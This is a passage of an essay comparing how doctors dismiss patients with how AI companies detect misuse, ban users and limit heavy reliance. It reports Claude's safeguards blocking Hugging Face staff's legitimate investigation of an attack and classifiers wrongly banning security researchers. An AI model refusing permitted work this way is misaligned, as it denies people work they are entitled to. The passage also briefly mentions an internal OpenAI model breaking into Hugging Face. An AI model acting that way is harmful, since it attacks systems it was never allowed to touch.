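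She sued again and lost. The appeal court agreed that Weaver had given enough notice and met all his obligations. The trial judge had said Weaver had "the patience of Job". The two hospitals had no duty to admit her as a regular patient either. California law required emergency departments to treat people in immediate danger, so the hospitals would have had to treat her if she arrived in that condition, but the court didn't think a lifelong need for treatment was itself an emergency.

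The judges also suggested, though the case didn't require it, that a hospital controlling a scarce, life-saving resource is arguably a kind of public service and shouldn't withhold it arbitrarily. One hospital shouldn't have sole responsibility for a disruptive patient just because she chose it, they said, but the providers in an area might have a collective responsibility to share such patients over time. A court could enforce a plan for doing so. The court didn't impose one here because it had no evidence that these hospitals were the only ones Payton could reach, and it thought her behaviour justified even a collective refusal.

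Payton continued to receive dialysis throughout the case because the courts had ordered Weaver to keep treating her until the appeal ended. The judges hoped she would use the remaining time to accept a conservator, someone with legal power to arrange her care. Her lawyers thought they could find her a place in a closed psychiatric facility.

Weaver would probably also win under today's federal rule. Some of his reasons for discharging the patient, such as her breaking her diet, would no longer count, but endangering other patients' treatment would. Over 15 months and three letters, he had also done most of what the rule now requires, and few online services are likely to have tried as hard to keep a user before banning them.

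### How far a doctor's commitment goes

Weaver may have met his legal duty without doing everything a good doctor should. The doctors Timothy Quill and Christine Cassel argued in 1995 that nonabandonment is one of a physician's central obligations, and they meant much more by it than giving proper notice. On their view, a doctor makes an open-ended commitment to care about the patient and to keep working on problems together, even when nobody knows what to do next. Ethicists often examine a single decision, such as whether to send the third letter, but each decision leads to others, and Quill and Cassel wanted doctors to stay for those too. How deep the commitment goes may depend on the personalities, values and shared history of doctor and patient.

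Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher, replied that year that nonabandonment was an old obligation, and the history supports him. Lagay notes that the AMA's 1847 warning followed Hippocratic standards, which may have been needed because doctors avoided hopeless cases to protect their reputations.

What the duty is based on matters more than how old it is. If it grows out of a shared history, a charming patient of ten years can expect a lot and a rude new patient very little, even if the new patient is sicker. If it comes with the job, every patient has the same claim, but the duty can only include things that every doctor can manage. That covers giving notice and transferring care, but probably not treating Brenda Payton for the rest of her life.

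Only the version that comes with the job could apply to an AI company, since no one there has a shared history with the user. This is awkward for companion chatbots, which can generate promises of lifelong commitment that the company running them hasn't made.

### How often doctors drop patients, and which ones

Most American practices sometimes dismiss patients. Ann O'Malley and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica surveyed 794 primary care practices and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017. MDedge's *Value-based care didn't trigger spikes in patient dismissals* reports that 89% of the practices in a federal payment experiment had dismissed at least one patient in the previous two years, as had 92% of a comparison group. Most had dismissed 20 or fewer, but JUCM reports that 8% had dismissed 51 or more.

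Advisory Board's *The 7 top reasons doctors 'fire' patients* (2017) reports that, among practices that had dismissed patients, 81% had done so for extremely disruptive or inappropriate behaviour, 78% for breaking rules on pain medicines and controlled drugs, and 74% for repeatedly missing appointments. Fewer had dismissed patients for not following medical advice (45%), which a dialysis unit is not allowed to do, or for breaking rules on paying bills (39%).

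These figures count practices rather than patients, so a practice that dismissed one patient for shouting and thirty for missing appointments would count once under each heading. Groisser, Reyes Nieva and colleagues avoided this problem in *Terminations in Primary Care* by going through the records of 16 Massachusetts clinics. They found 536 dismissals among about 158,000 patients over four and a half years, or roughly 8 per 10,000 patients a year. Missed appointments accounted for 38% of the dismissals and bad behaviour for 22%. Doctors answering a survey may remember dismissals for bad behaviour more readily, or prefer to mention them.

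A patient's chance of being dismissed depended heavily on the clinic, with rates ranging from 4 to 119 per 10,000 patients over the whole period. Two clinics accounted for 43% of all dismissals, apparently because they enforced missed-appointment rules more strictly, and two doctors at one clinic accounted for 18%.

The risk of dismissal also varied with patients' employment and race. After adjusting for other characteristics, Groisser and colleagues found that the odds of dismissal were about nine times as high for people unemployed because of a disability as for people in full-time work, and 1.77 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. The study can't show how much of this was prejudice. A rule that drops anyone who misses three appointments could produce part of the gap without any ill will, since a disabled person without a car is likely to miss more of them. For 38% of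 the dismissed patients, the records showed no new primary care doctor. Some of them may have found one elsewhere, but the figure is worrying because the system relies on giving patients time to find a replacement.

AI companies could make the same mistake about their own bans. Staff who remember the malware and scam cases may believe that most bans are for similar abuse, even if a crude automatic rule causes most of them. The company would have to count banned users by reason to find out.

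### Which rules fit an AI company

Doctors are fiduciaries because patients trust them with their bodies and secrets and usually can't judge the advice they get. A programmer who pays for Claude by the month is buying a tool, and doesn't need Anthropic to put her interests above its own. Without a fiduciary duty, there is little basis for making a company find a banned user another provider, or serve him at its own expense until he finds one. But a user's claim to notice, reasons and a copy of the records doesn't depend on that duty. Tenants, for example, expect notice from landlords, who aren't their fiduciaries. The case for doing more is stronger if a company invites the kind of trust that patients give doctors, for example by selling its chatbot as a therapist.

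Licensing mostly affects who enforces the rules. A medical board can discipline a doctor for a bad dismissal, although the North Carolina Medical Board's *From behind closed doors* says that such cases don't often lead to public action. An AI company has no comparable licence, but it can still adopt the parts of the dialysis rule that don't need a regulator, such as recording what it tried before a ban and having two people approve a serious one. IPRO reviews any dialysis unit that reports more than two involuntary discharges or transfers in a month, or three in a quarter. A company could likewise investigate any classifier or reviewer whose number of bans suddenly rises.

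Weaver had known Payton for years when he sent his first letter. An AI company may have a long record of someone's chats and still not know how old they are, whether the murder they keep describing is in a novel, or whether they have anyone else to talk to. It therefore can't adjust the notice period to each person as a doctor can, and would do better to give everyone the same decent minimum and let people ask for longer. The British duty to raise the problem with the patient first becomes more important, because a company that knows less about someone is more likely to be wrong about them.

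The number of users rules out some of medicine's methods. At the rate in the Massachusetts clinics, a service with 100 million users would drop 80,000 people a year. It could hardly invite each of them in to talk, as Mr Jones's doctor should, but 80,000 written explanations would cost very little, and staff could concentrate on the users with the most to lose. The company also faces a problem that doctors rarely have, because one scammer can open a thousand accounts, and it needs to close them immediately. The dialysis exception for immediate threats fits this case well, as long as the company explains itself soon afterwards and keeps the exception just as narrow, which should exclude swearing at the chatbot.

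Most users can also replace a chatbot far more easily than a patient can replace a dialysis unit. The AMA's standard allows for this, since it calls only for enough time to find someone else. Many users would need almost no time, though a company like Belo might need weeks.

The California court's idea of sharing difficult patients has little use while several AI companies compete for customers. It would become relevant if the companies began to share lists of banned users. IPRO forbids dialysis units to blacklist patients, and the GMC's rule on medical records has a similar purpose. A list confined to proven fraudsters would be easier to defend, but a person one company dropped for relying on its chatbot too much should be able to start again elsewhere without a warning attached to their name.

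## Misuse: finding it, getting it wrong and choosing a response

An AI company has to use chats, uploads, login records and payment details to work out who is misusing its service. It never sees its users, whereas Dr Weaver's staff were in the room when Brenda Payton pulled the needle out of her leg.

### From the first signal to the sanction

Suppose a man asks Claude to write a program that steals passwords. Classifiers check the conversation as it happens. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once, each detecting a different harm. Together they must process trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so each check has to use little computing power.

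If a classifier flags the request as a likely attempt to make malware, Anthropic can automatically steer the reply away from harm by adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides Claude's behaviour. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops Claude from replying at all. The man still has his account and may not realise that anything has happened.

To find images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic and OpenAI both use hash-matching, in which a program converts an uploaded image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. A match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, because someone has already identified the original image as abuse. But hash-matching can't find an image that nobody has catalogued.

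Some misuse is visible only across many chats. Asking for help with one affectionate message to a widower is fine, but someone who asks for three hundred a day is probably running a romance scam. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compare what they find with outside reports, and watch hacker forums.

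Other signals don't depend on what a person types. VPNLab's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) points out that OpenAI's rules allow it to block someone who connects from a country it doesn't serve. An honest user can be blocked under this rule for using a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. In early November 2026, OpenAI also began to limit how many paid accounts could share one device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Among the users who complained of closures that month were people with student accounts, shared team seats, and accounts bought at lower prices in Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt. OpenAI seems to have been looking for resellers, but it had not explained the closures by November 8, and some of the users said that only they had used their accounts. A family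 that shares a laptop and a credit card could also look much like a small reseller.

After a program flags an account, a person may look at it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's past behaviour. They may dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review, or find a violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the team "may review" flagged content. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions, while people audit the system and decide edge cases. Under that arrangement, a user whose score was far above the threshold might lose access without anyone reading the chat.

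The company then chooses a response. OpenAI says it considers the law, how severe the violation is, and whether the user has broken the rules before. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked reply as the typical response, with bans for "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. When OpenAI decides that an offence warrants a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately, and may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones.

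Anthropic can also disable a single tool. Before it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, tests suggested that spammers could benefit from it, so Anthropic prepared a way to switch it off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. A wrongly suspected user would lose that feature but could still chat with Claude.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, and 1 in 1,000 is a violator. Its detector catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

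The detector flags 99,000 of the 100,000 violators. It also flags 499,500 innocent users, or half a percent of the 99.9 million. About 17% of the flags are therefore correct. If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban about five innocent people for each violator.

Human review greatly reduces wrongful bans but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose reviewers clear 95% of the innocent users and mistakenly clear 5% of the guilty ones. The company then bans 94,050 violators and 24,975 innocent people, so about 79% of its bans are right and 21% are wrong.

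The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of users who are violators, *s* the share of violators that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent users it flags. The share of flags that are right is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the same invented detector and the same reviewers, the result depends heavily on how common the offence is:

| Violators among users | Flags that are right | Bans that are right after review |
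|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 79% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 27% |

The worst kinds of misuse are probably among the rarest. Far more people share a password than plan a bombing. A process that works well against password-sharing could therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags for planning a bombing, even if a person checks every case.

A company can demand a higher score before it flags anyone. Suppose a stricter setting on the 1-in-1,000 detector catches only 80% of violators but flags 0.05% of innocent users. After the same review, the company would ban about 2,500 innocent people instead of 25,000, but about 18,000 more violators would escape. The stricter setting is easy to choose if the violators are sharing passwords, but much harder to justify if each of them is defrauding pensioners.

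Reviewing every flag might also cost less than it sounds. At five minutes each, the 598,500 flags in the original example would take about 50,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 28 people. A company with 100 million users could afford that, though the cost would rise quickly if the detector ran every day and kept flagging new people.

The bigger worry is that reviewers may be less accurate than the example assumes. If they see only the few lines that triggered the classifier, they may repeat its mistake. They need the rest of the conversation and enough time to read it.

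Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans on appeal in the second half of 2025. Social media shows how large the numbers can get. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) analysed a European Union database in which online platforms report their moderation decisions. In the second half of 2025, the platforms reported more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations a month, and Meta was responsible for the vast majority. If 1% of those terminations were mistakes, platforms would be wrongly terminating 100,000 accounts a month.

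### Innocent work that looks like an attack

Classifiers often have to infer a person's purpose from words that both criminals and honest people use. In July 2022, Grimm got access to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and asked for a Francis Bacon painting of a crucified pope. Bacon often painted both popes and crucifixions. The system returned a warning that the request might break the content policy and that further violations might lead to automatic suspension. Grimm could not tell which rule the prompt might have broken, and so had no good way to avoid another violation.

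Computer security has the same problem, with higher stakes. Defenders study malware, look for flaws and write code that exploits them, and so do attackers. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user called tanwe reports losing a ChatGPT account over résumés. Tanwe says the job was recruiting for security firms, and the résumés contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work for clients. OpenAI rejected an appeal, and after tanwe posted on its forum, someone who replied moved the case to a support ticket. Only tanwe has described what was in the chats, but if that account is accurate, anyone who read a whole résumé should have seen the mistake.

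In a better-known case, a security researcher who posts as @log4j announced on October 23, 2026 that OpenAI had closed their account for "Cyber Abuse" and that they had lost about $500 in credit. The researcher said they had only been reverse engineering their own Samsung TV (taking apart its software to see how it works), and that they had done so locally, on their own equipment. They denied ever using OpenAI's models to find flaws for an attack or to build tools for one. OpenAI never said publicly what its system had detected, so the only account of what led to the ban is the researcher's.

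On November 3 the researcher posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised and admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email did not mention reverse engineering, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). But a week earlier roon, an OpenAI researcher, had written that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the line is hard to draw. He added that Codex, the company's coding agent, had never prohibited reverse engineering. OpenAI's detection system had apparently blocked the account for work that the company's policy allowed.

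Caution can also obstruct people responding to an attack. After an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Claude. According to 新智元, Claude's safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack and blocked many of the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attacker's actions. A criminal can switch models just as easily, so blocking ambiguous security work may hinder defenders without stopping many attackers.

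Some mistaken suspensions have nothing to do with users' behaviour. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI began investigating login problems at 1:26 p.m. UTC, and about two hours later announced that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It restored access, emailed the people affected, and worked to fix the resulting problems with their subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) lists the incident as lasting 2 hours 42 minutes, while Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) shows that OpenAI marked it resolved after almost 17 hours.

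Even the longer figure is much shorter than the television owner's 11 days. A fault that locks out many people at once is easy to notice, and OpenAI could fix it for all of them at once. A single false positive doesn't show up in aggregate data, so the company may never learn of it unless the user complains.

### Verified access for security work

Both companies now let security researchers verify their identity in advance, so that a classifier doesn't have to infer it. OpenAI began testing its scheme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and by April planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI limits the scheme to defensive work on systems the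 user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws, and is open to paying individuals. Applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after a week.

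The next level lets teams attack systems with the owner's permission, and the highest covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Only organisations can apply for these two levels. No level allows extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage.

Violators should be rarer among vetted researchers than among the general public, so if a company used the same detector on both groups, its flags on vetted researchers would be even less likely to be right. The company therefore has good reason to relax its detector for people it has vetted. Anthropic does this, but warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. In an email to one member of the program, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting suspected false positives and said its team would review the specific block.

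These schemes have drawbacks. Anthropic requires members, except some exempt organisations, to let it keep data to monitor for misuse. It may also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A researcher who works under a pseudonym may not want to hand over a passport. Someone curious about their own television might never think of applying, and shouldn't lose their account because they didn't.

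Approval doesn't guarantee that an account will stay open either. VPNLab repeats a report that one of the Pro subscribers who lost access in November belonged to an OpenAI programme for security specialists. If that's right, OpenAI had already checked the person's identity, so it could much more easily have asked them a question before closing the account.

### Choosing the mildest measure that works

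Part of the proportionality test is whether a measure does more harm than good. That depends largely on the share of flags that are right. In the invented example, a company that acts on raw flags acts against five innocent people for each violator. That is reasonable if the company is closing chats to interrupt a scammer, since each innocent person loses only a minute or two, but it is absurd if the company is permanently closing accounts to catch someone sharing a password. If the company reviews the flags first, it bans nearly four violators for each innocent person, which makes a ban for something serious much easier to defend.

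Claude's power to end a conversation is one of the milder responses to misuse, since Claude should use it only as a last resort and the user's account stays open. Anthropic also let Claude end a chat at the user's request, according to its announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). It expected the vast majority of people never to notice the feature and asked anyone surprised by it to send feedback. A false positive does so little harm that a formal appeal is hardly needed.

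The feature is mild partly because it was never meant to protect the public. In Anthropic's tests, Claude tended to end chats when people persisted with abuse or harmful requests, including requests for sexual content involving minors and information that could enable terrorism. Ending the chat is a sensible response to persistent insults, but it does almost nothing to stop someone who wants to poison a reservoir, because they can open another chat and rephrase the question. In that case, the company needs to investigate the account.

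A company has options between closing a chat and closing an account. It can warn the user, block a feature, or suspend the account until someone has reviewed it. A suspension stops a dangerous user just as quickly as a ban does, and the company can undo it if a reviewer clears the user. So when a case is urgent but the only evidence so far is a classifier's score, the company should normally suspend. How much this harms an innocent user depends mostly on how long the review takes. A suspension that is a nuisance for two days would be close to a ban if it lasted two months and the user needed the account for work.

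Google skipped the milder measures when it acted against subscribers who used outside tools. In 2026 some users of Antigravity, its coding app, found that Google had disabled the service on their accounts for breaking its terms. Leonardo_Lopez asked why in *Antigravity ban*, a thread on Google's developer forum, and a reply cited a rule against accessing the service through third-party software, such as the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. A second user in the thread, who paid for Google's Ultra plan, wrote that five days after the ban they had received no reply to an appeal or an email, and had moved to another provider.

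Google has a fair reason to object to these tools, because an agent that runs all night can use far more computing power than a person typing, and a fixed-price subscription may not cover the cost. But Google could end the breach by blocking the outside tool and telling the subscriber why. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user says they didn't use OpenCode, another coding tool, but found after their suspension that an OpenCode gateway was connected to their account. They disconnected it immediately. They had been told to expect access within 72 hours, but were still locked out more than 90 hours after appealing.

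These few forum posts don't show how many people Google banned or what else its records contained. If the posts are accurate, though, a ban was harsher than necessary, because a message naming the tool would probably have solved the problem in an afternoon. Google would have a better case for banning someone who reconnected the tool after a warning or who was selling access to others.

### Banning an organisation for one member's conduct

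One Monday morning in April 2026, about 70 people at an agricultural technology company got emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts. One of them, alpinisme, writes in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that they first assumed the ban was personal and tried to remember what they might have done. Then colleagues began comparing emails on Slack. Nobody, including the administrators, had received a warning, and a day and a half later the company was still waiting for an answer to its appeal.

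The staff couldn't tell what had caused the suspension. Alpinisme wondered whether it was their conversations about fertiliser, which can be used to make explosives, or about GPS satellites. The cause might have been one employee's conduct, as alpinisme suspected, or a false positive like the one that shut out more than 60 people at Belo. Without knowing the reason, the company could neither discipline anyone responsible nor show that Anthropic had made a mistake.

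Anthropic left the company's separate API account running, so the company's software could still send requests to Claude. A renewal bill arrived after the suspension, but the administrators could no longer see their usage or billing because Anthropic had blocked their email addresses. Anthropic had little reason to suspend all 70 people unless it thought the company was dangerous, and in that case it had reason to close the API account too. Most likely nobody had considered the two accounts together.

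Alpinisme mainly objects that a disgruntled employee or a careless intern could cause everyone else to lose access. A milder measure is usually available. Anthropic advises businesses that build on its API to consider assigning an ID to each user, so that they can take more targeted action against misuse. On a team plan each member already has an account, so Anthropic could suspend the flagged account and ask an administrator to investigate.

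Suspending the whole organisation makes sense when the organisation itself is the problem. A company that exists to run investment scams shouldn't keep its other 69 accounts because only one was used to write the script. Suspending everyone may also be necessary when they share one login, the misuse is serious, and the provider can't tell who is responsible. The provider should then restore access for the other users as soon as it can tell them apart from whoever misused the service.

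### What justifies an immediate ban

A provider is right to ban a user immediately when waiting would give them time to seriously hurt other people and the evidence is strong enough that the user's explanation is unlikely to change the decision.

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case for cutting off a user. If an uploaded image matches a known one and a reviewer confirms the match, no milder measure is worth trying. The company should also report the image. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US child-protection clearing house, in the second half of 2025.

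Organised fraud usually justifies a ban too. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation. A scam network uses its accounts mostly for scams, so a ban interrupts little innocent use.

A provider can ban a user for misuse before any harm has happened. In 2025 Anthropic described banning someone who was using Claude to build tools for collecting leaked security-camera passwords and breaking into the cameras. Anthropic didn't know whether the person had succeeded, but waiting to find out would have been foolish.

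Strong evidence often takes time to gather. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel. Its website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, so the danger was less urgent than in a scam. But OpenAI's investigators had also examined the website and the efforts to hide who ran it, which gave them far more confidence than chats and a classifier's score would have. Once they had that confidence, there was no reason to leave the accounts open.

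Distillation, in which developers collect a model's answers in bulk to train a rival, is a harder case. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has banned accounts over a coordinated distillation effort, and that its new usage policies, due to take effect on November 20, 2026, restrict using its models to train replacements. The harm falls mainly on the company, but a warning might prompt the developer to collect answers faster. A suspension stops the copying and leaves time to check whether the account has a legitimate reason for heavy use, such as a student's large project.

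Violence is the hardest category, because the harm is serious and people have many innocent reasons to write about it. OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy for using its tools to assist in committing violence, and acknowledges that people also discuss violence in fiction, history and politics. Zero tolerance is sensible when a plan is proven, but applying it to a classifier's score would ban crime novelists. If a chat seems to describe a real attack, the company should suspend the account at once, have someone read the whole conversation within hours, and make the ban permanent if the plan is real. The company may also need to call the police, because a ban only takes away one tool.

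For most other misuse, the provider can warn the user before cutting them off. Someone who shares a password, connects an outside tool or logs in through a VPN may be costing the company money, but isn't likely to hurt anyone in the next week. The same is true of a security researcher who is taking apart a television, unless there is some sign that they have another target.

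## When heavy reliance is the reason for a limit

A person can follow every rule and still seem to be in trouble. Suppose a man spends his nights telling ChatGPT about secret messages he thinks he has found in licence plates. He pays for his subscription and threatens nobody, so the only justification OpenAI could give for cutting him off is his own good.

### The proposal that chatbots should hang up

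In October 2025 the journalist James O'Donnell argued in *MIT Technology Review* that AI companies should let their chatbots "hang up" on some users. A chatbot will keep answering as long as someone keeps typing, and endless conversation can feed a delusion or deepen a crisis. A friend who heard about the licence plates at two in the morning would eventually get tired or ring the man's sister.

Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours. That is about one message every two minutes, which leaves little or no time for sleep, and losing sleep tends to make mania worse. If the figure is right, an eight-hour pause might have helped the user more than any reply.

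The company's own safeguards are also harder to maintain in long chats. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as an area where its safeguards need strengthening. This is a reason to end a very long session even if the user is thinking clearly, though starting a new chat might be enough.

Nobody yet knows how well ending the chat would work. Wong describes an MIT study that simulated more than 2,000 conversations based on 18 publicly reported cases, with chatbots playing the distressed users. Such a simulation can show how a model responds to a delusion, but not what happens to the person after the chat ends.

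### The risks of stepping in

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against this kind of interference in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a person's own good was not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything. But if someone is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn them, Mill would let a passer-by grab them, because they don't want to fall in the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

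Mill argues in *On Liberty* that a person who wants to cross a risky bridge should be warned but not stopped, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly. Most heavy chatbot users are like the person at the bridge. A woman who prefers her AI companion to going on dates may be making a mistake, but she knows far more than the company does about what those dates are like. A manic user is closer to Mill's exception.

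A company could fairly reply that it isn't forcing anyone, only declining to supply its own service, as a barman does when he refuses a drunk another whisky. That makes a limit easier to justify than a law against heavy use would be. But an AI company has to judge from text, while the barman can see the customer swaying. The user may also lose more than a drink, since he may need the same account for work.

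A user's state is hard to judge from text. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. On a service with 100 million weekly users, that would be 150,000 and 70,000 people. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly, and that catching a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false positives.

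If a company used the hypothetical detector from the misuse example to look for psychosis or mania, about seven in eight of its flags would be wrong. Many of the people wrongly flagged would be novelists, worried relatives or psychology students. Even a correct flag wouldn't show that the chatbot was making the person's condition worse.

Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies people's relationships with chatbots at the MIT Media Lab, says in KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)* that the effects depend on many factors and that much about the long term is still unknown. One person can do well with a chatbot that harms another.

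Stepping in can also hurt the user. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year of isolation and stress. Even without being cut off, the user felt rejected and manipulated when an update made the companion more distant, and grieved for it despite knowing it was software. The man with the licence plates might take a suspension as proof that somebody powerful wanted to silence him.

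### What heavy use does to people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels.

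This is a correlation, because the participants chose how long to chat. A woman whose marriage broke up during the trial might have chatted more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. The researchers did control the type of chatbot and conversation, and another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that these made no significant difference. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the results are weak evidence about someone who chats all night.

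*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 users of Character.AI, a companion service, twice, about a year apart. Heavier users tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they saw less of other people. The pattern held when the researchers excluded the 108 people who had stopped using the chatbot, but many of the original participants had dropped out of the study.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that lonely people may turn to chatbots for company and that this may then make them lonelier. If so, heavy use is partly a symptom of loneliness, and cutting someone off would not address the loneliness that led to it. The people most at risk may also have the least support to fall back on, since *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness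 for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) links seeking emotional support from AI companions to lower well-being among users with few social ties.

Other research is more favourable to chatbots. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether models encourage unhealthy attachment, cites work in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

Trials that assign people to use an AI companion tend to find little effect, good or bad. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial with 296 new university students. After two weeks, those who texted a random fellow student felt less lonely, but those who chatted with a supportive AI did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either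 chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had become more of a habit. Habit alone therefore seems a weak reason to suspend a user, since few people would want a company to suspend someone for playing word games too often.

The chatbot's manner matters more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open-weight model to make it more or less like a friend. The friendlier versions joked, expressed feelings and talked about experiences they could not have had. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. When conversations ended, people given the friendlier versions felt sadder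 than people given the colder ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They didn't find the model more helpful, and their psychological and social health was no better. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so this is good evidence that a company's design choices can create attachment.

### What happened when people stopped

Zhao, Wang and colleagues came closer to testing a cut-off in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They paid about half of a group of 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks. The rest stopped for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

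People who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. The two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after the experiment ended, but its members' mood and general well-being didn't measurably improve. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, stopping for longer probably caused the difference, though 26% of the one-day group didn't finish the study, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

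This only weakly supports cutting off heavy users. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, and those who used it for more hours a day benefited no more from stopping than the others. People who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week couldn't take part, which probably excluded many of the most dependent. The participants had also agreed to stop and knew when they could start again, unlike someone whose provider closes their account without warning. Zhao and colleagues doubt that complete abstention is practical or desirable.

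Other research also suggests that hours are a poor measure of dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots. These 74 used chatbots more often than the others, and their use had grown more, but the length of their sessions didn't differ. Their scores on existing questionnaires didn't indicate dependence. The researchers also warn that describing chatbot use in terms of addiction can make ordinary use look like an illness.

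### Why addiction clinics were told to stop expelling patients

Many addiction clinics used to expel patients who couldn't stop using. *It's Time to Stop Kicking People Out of Addiction Treatment* (White, Scott and colleagues, 2005) reported that publicly funded American programmes were expelling 18% of the people they admitted, or 288,000 patients, and that methadone programmes were expelling 31%. Common grounds were using alcohol or drugs, breaking programme rules and failing to pay, according to Chestnut Health Systems' *Stop Kicking People out of Addiction Treatment (2020 Update)* (2020).

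White and colleagues thought it was illogical to expel patients for using drugs. A clinic might, for example, admit a man because he can't control his drinking and then expel him for drinking. They knew of no other major health problem that doctors treated this way. They argued that addiction gradually weakens a person's will, so control over drinking should be the goal of treatment rather than a condition of entry.

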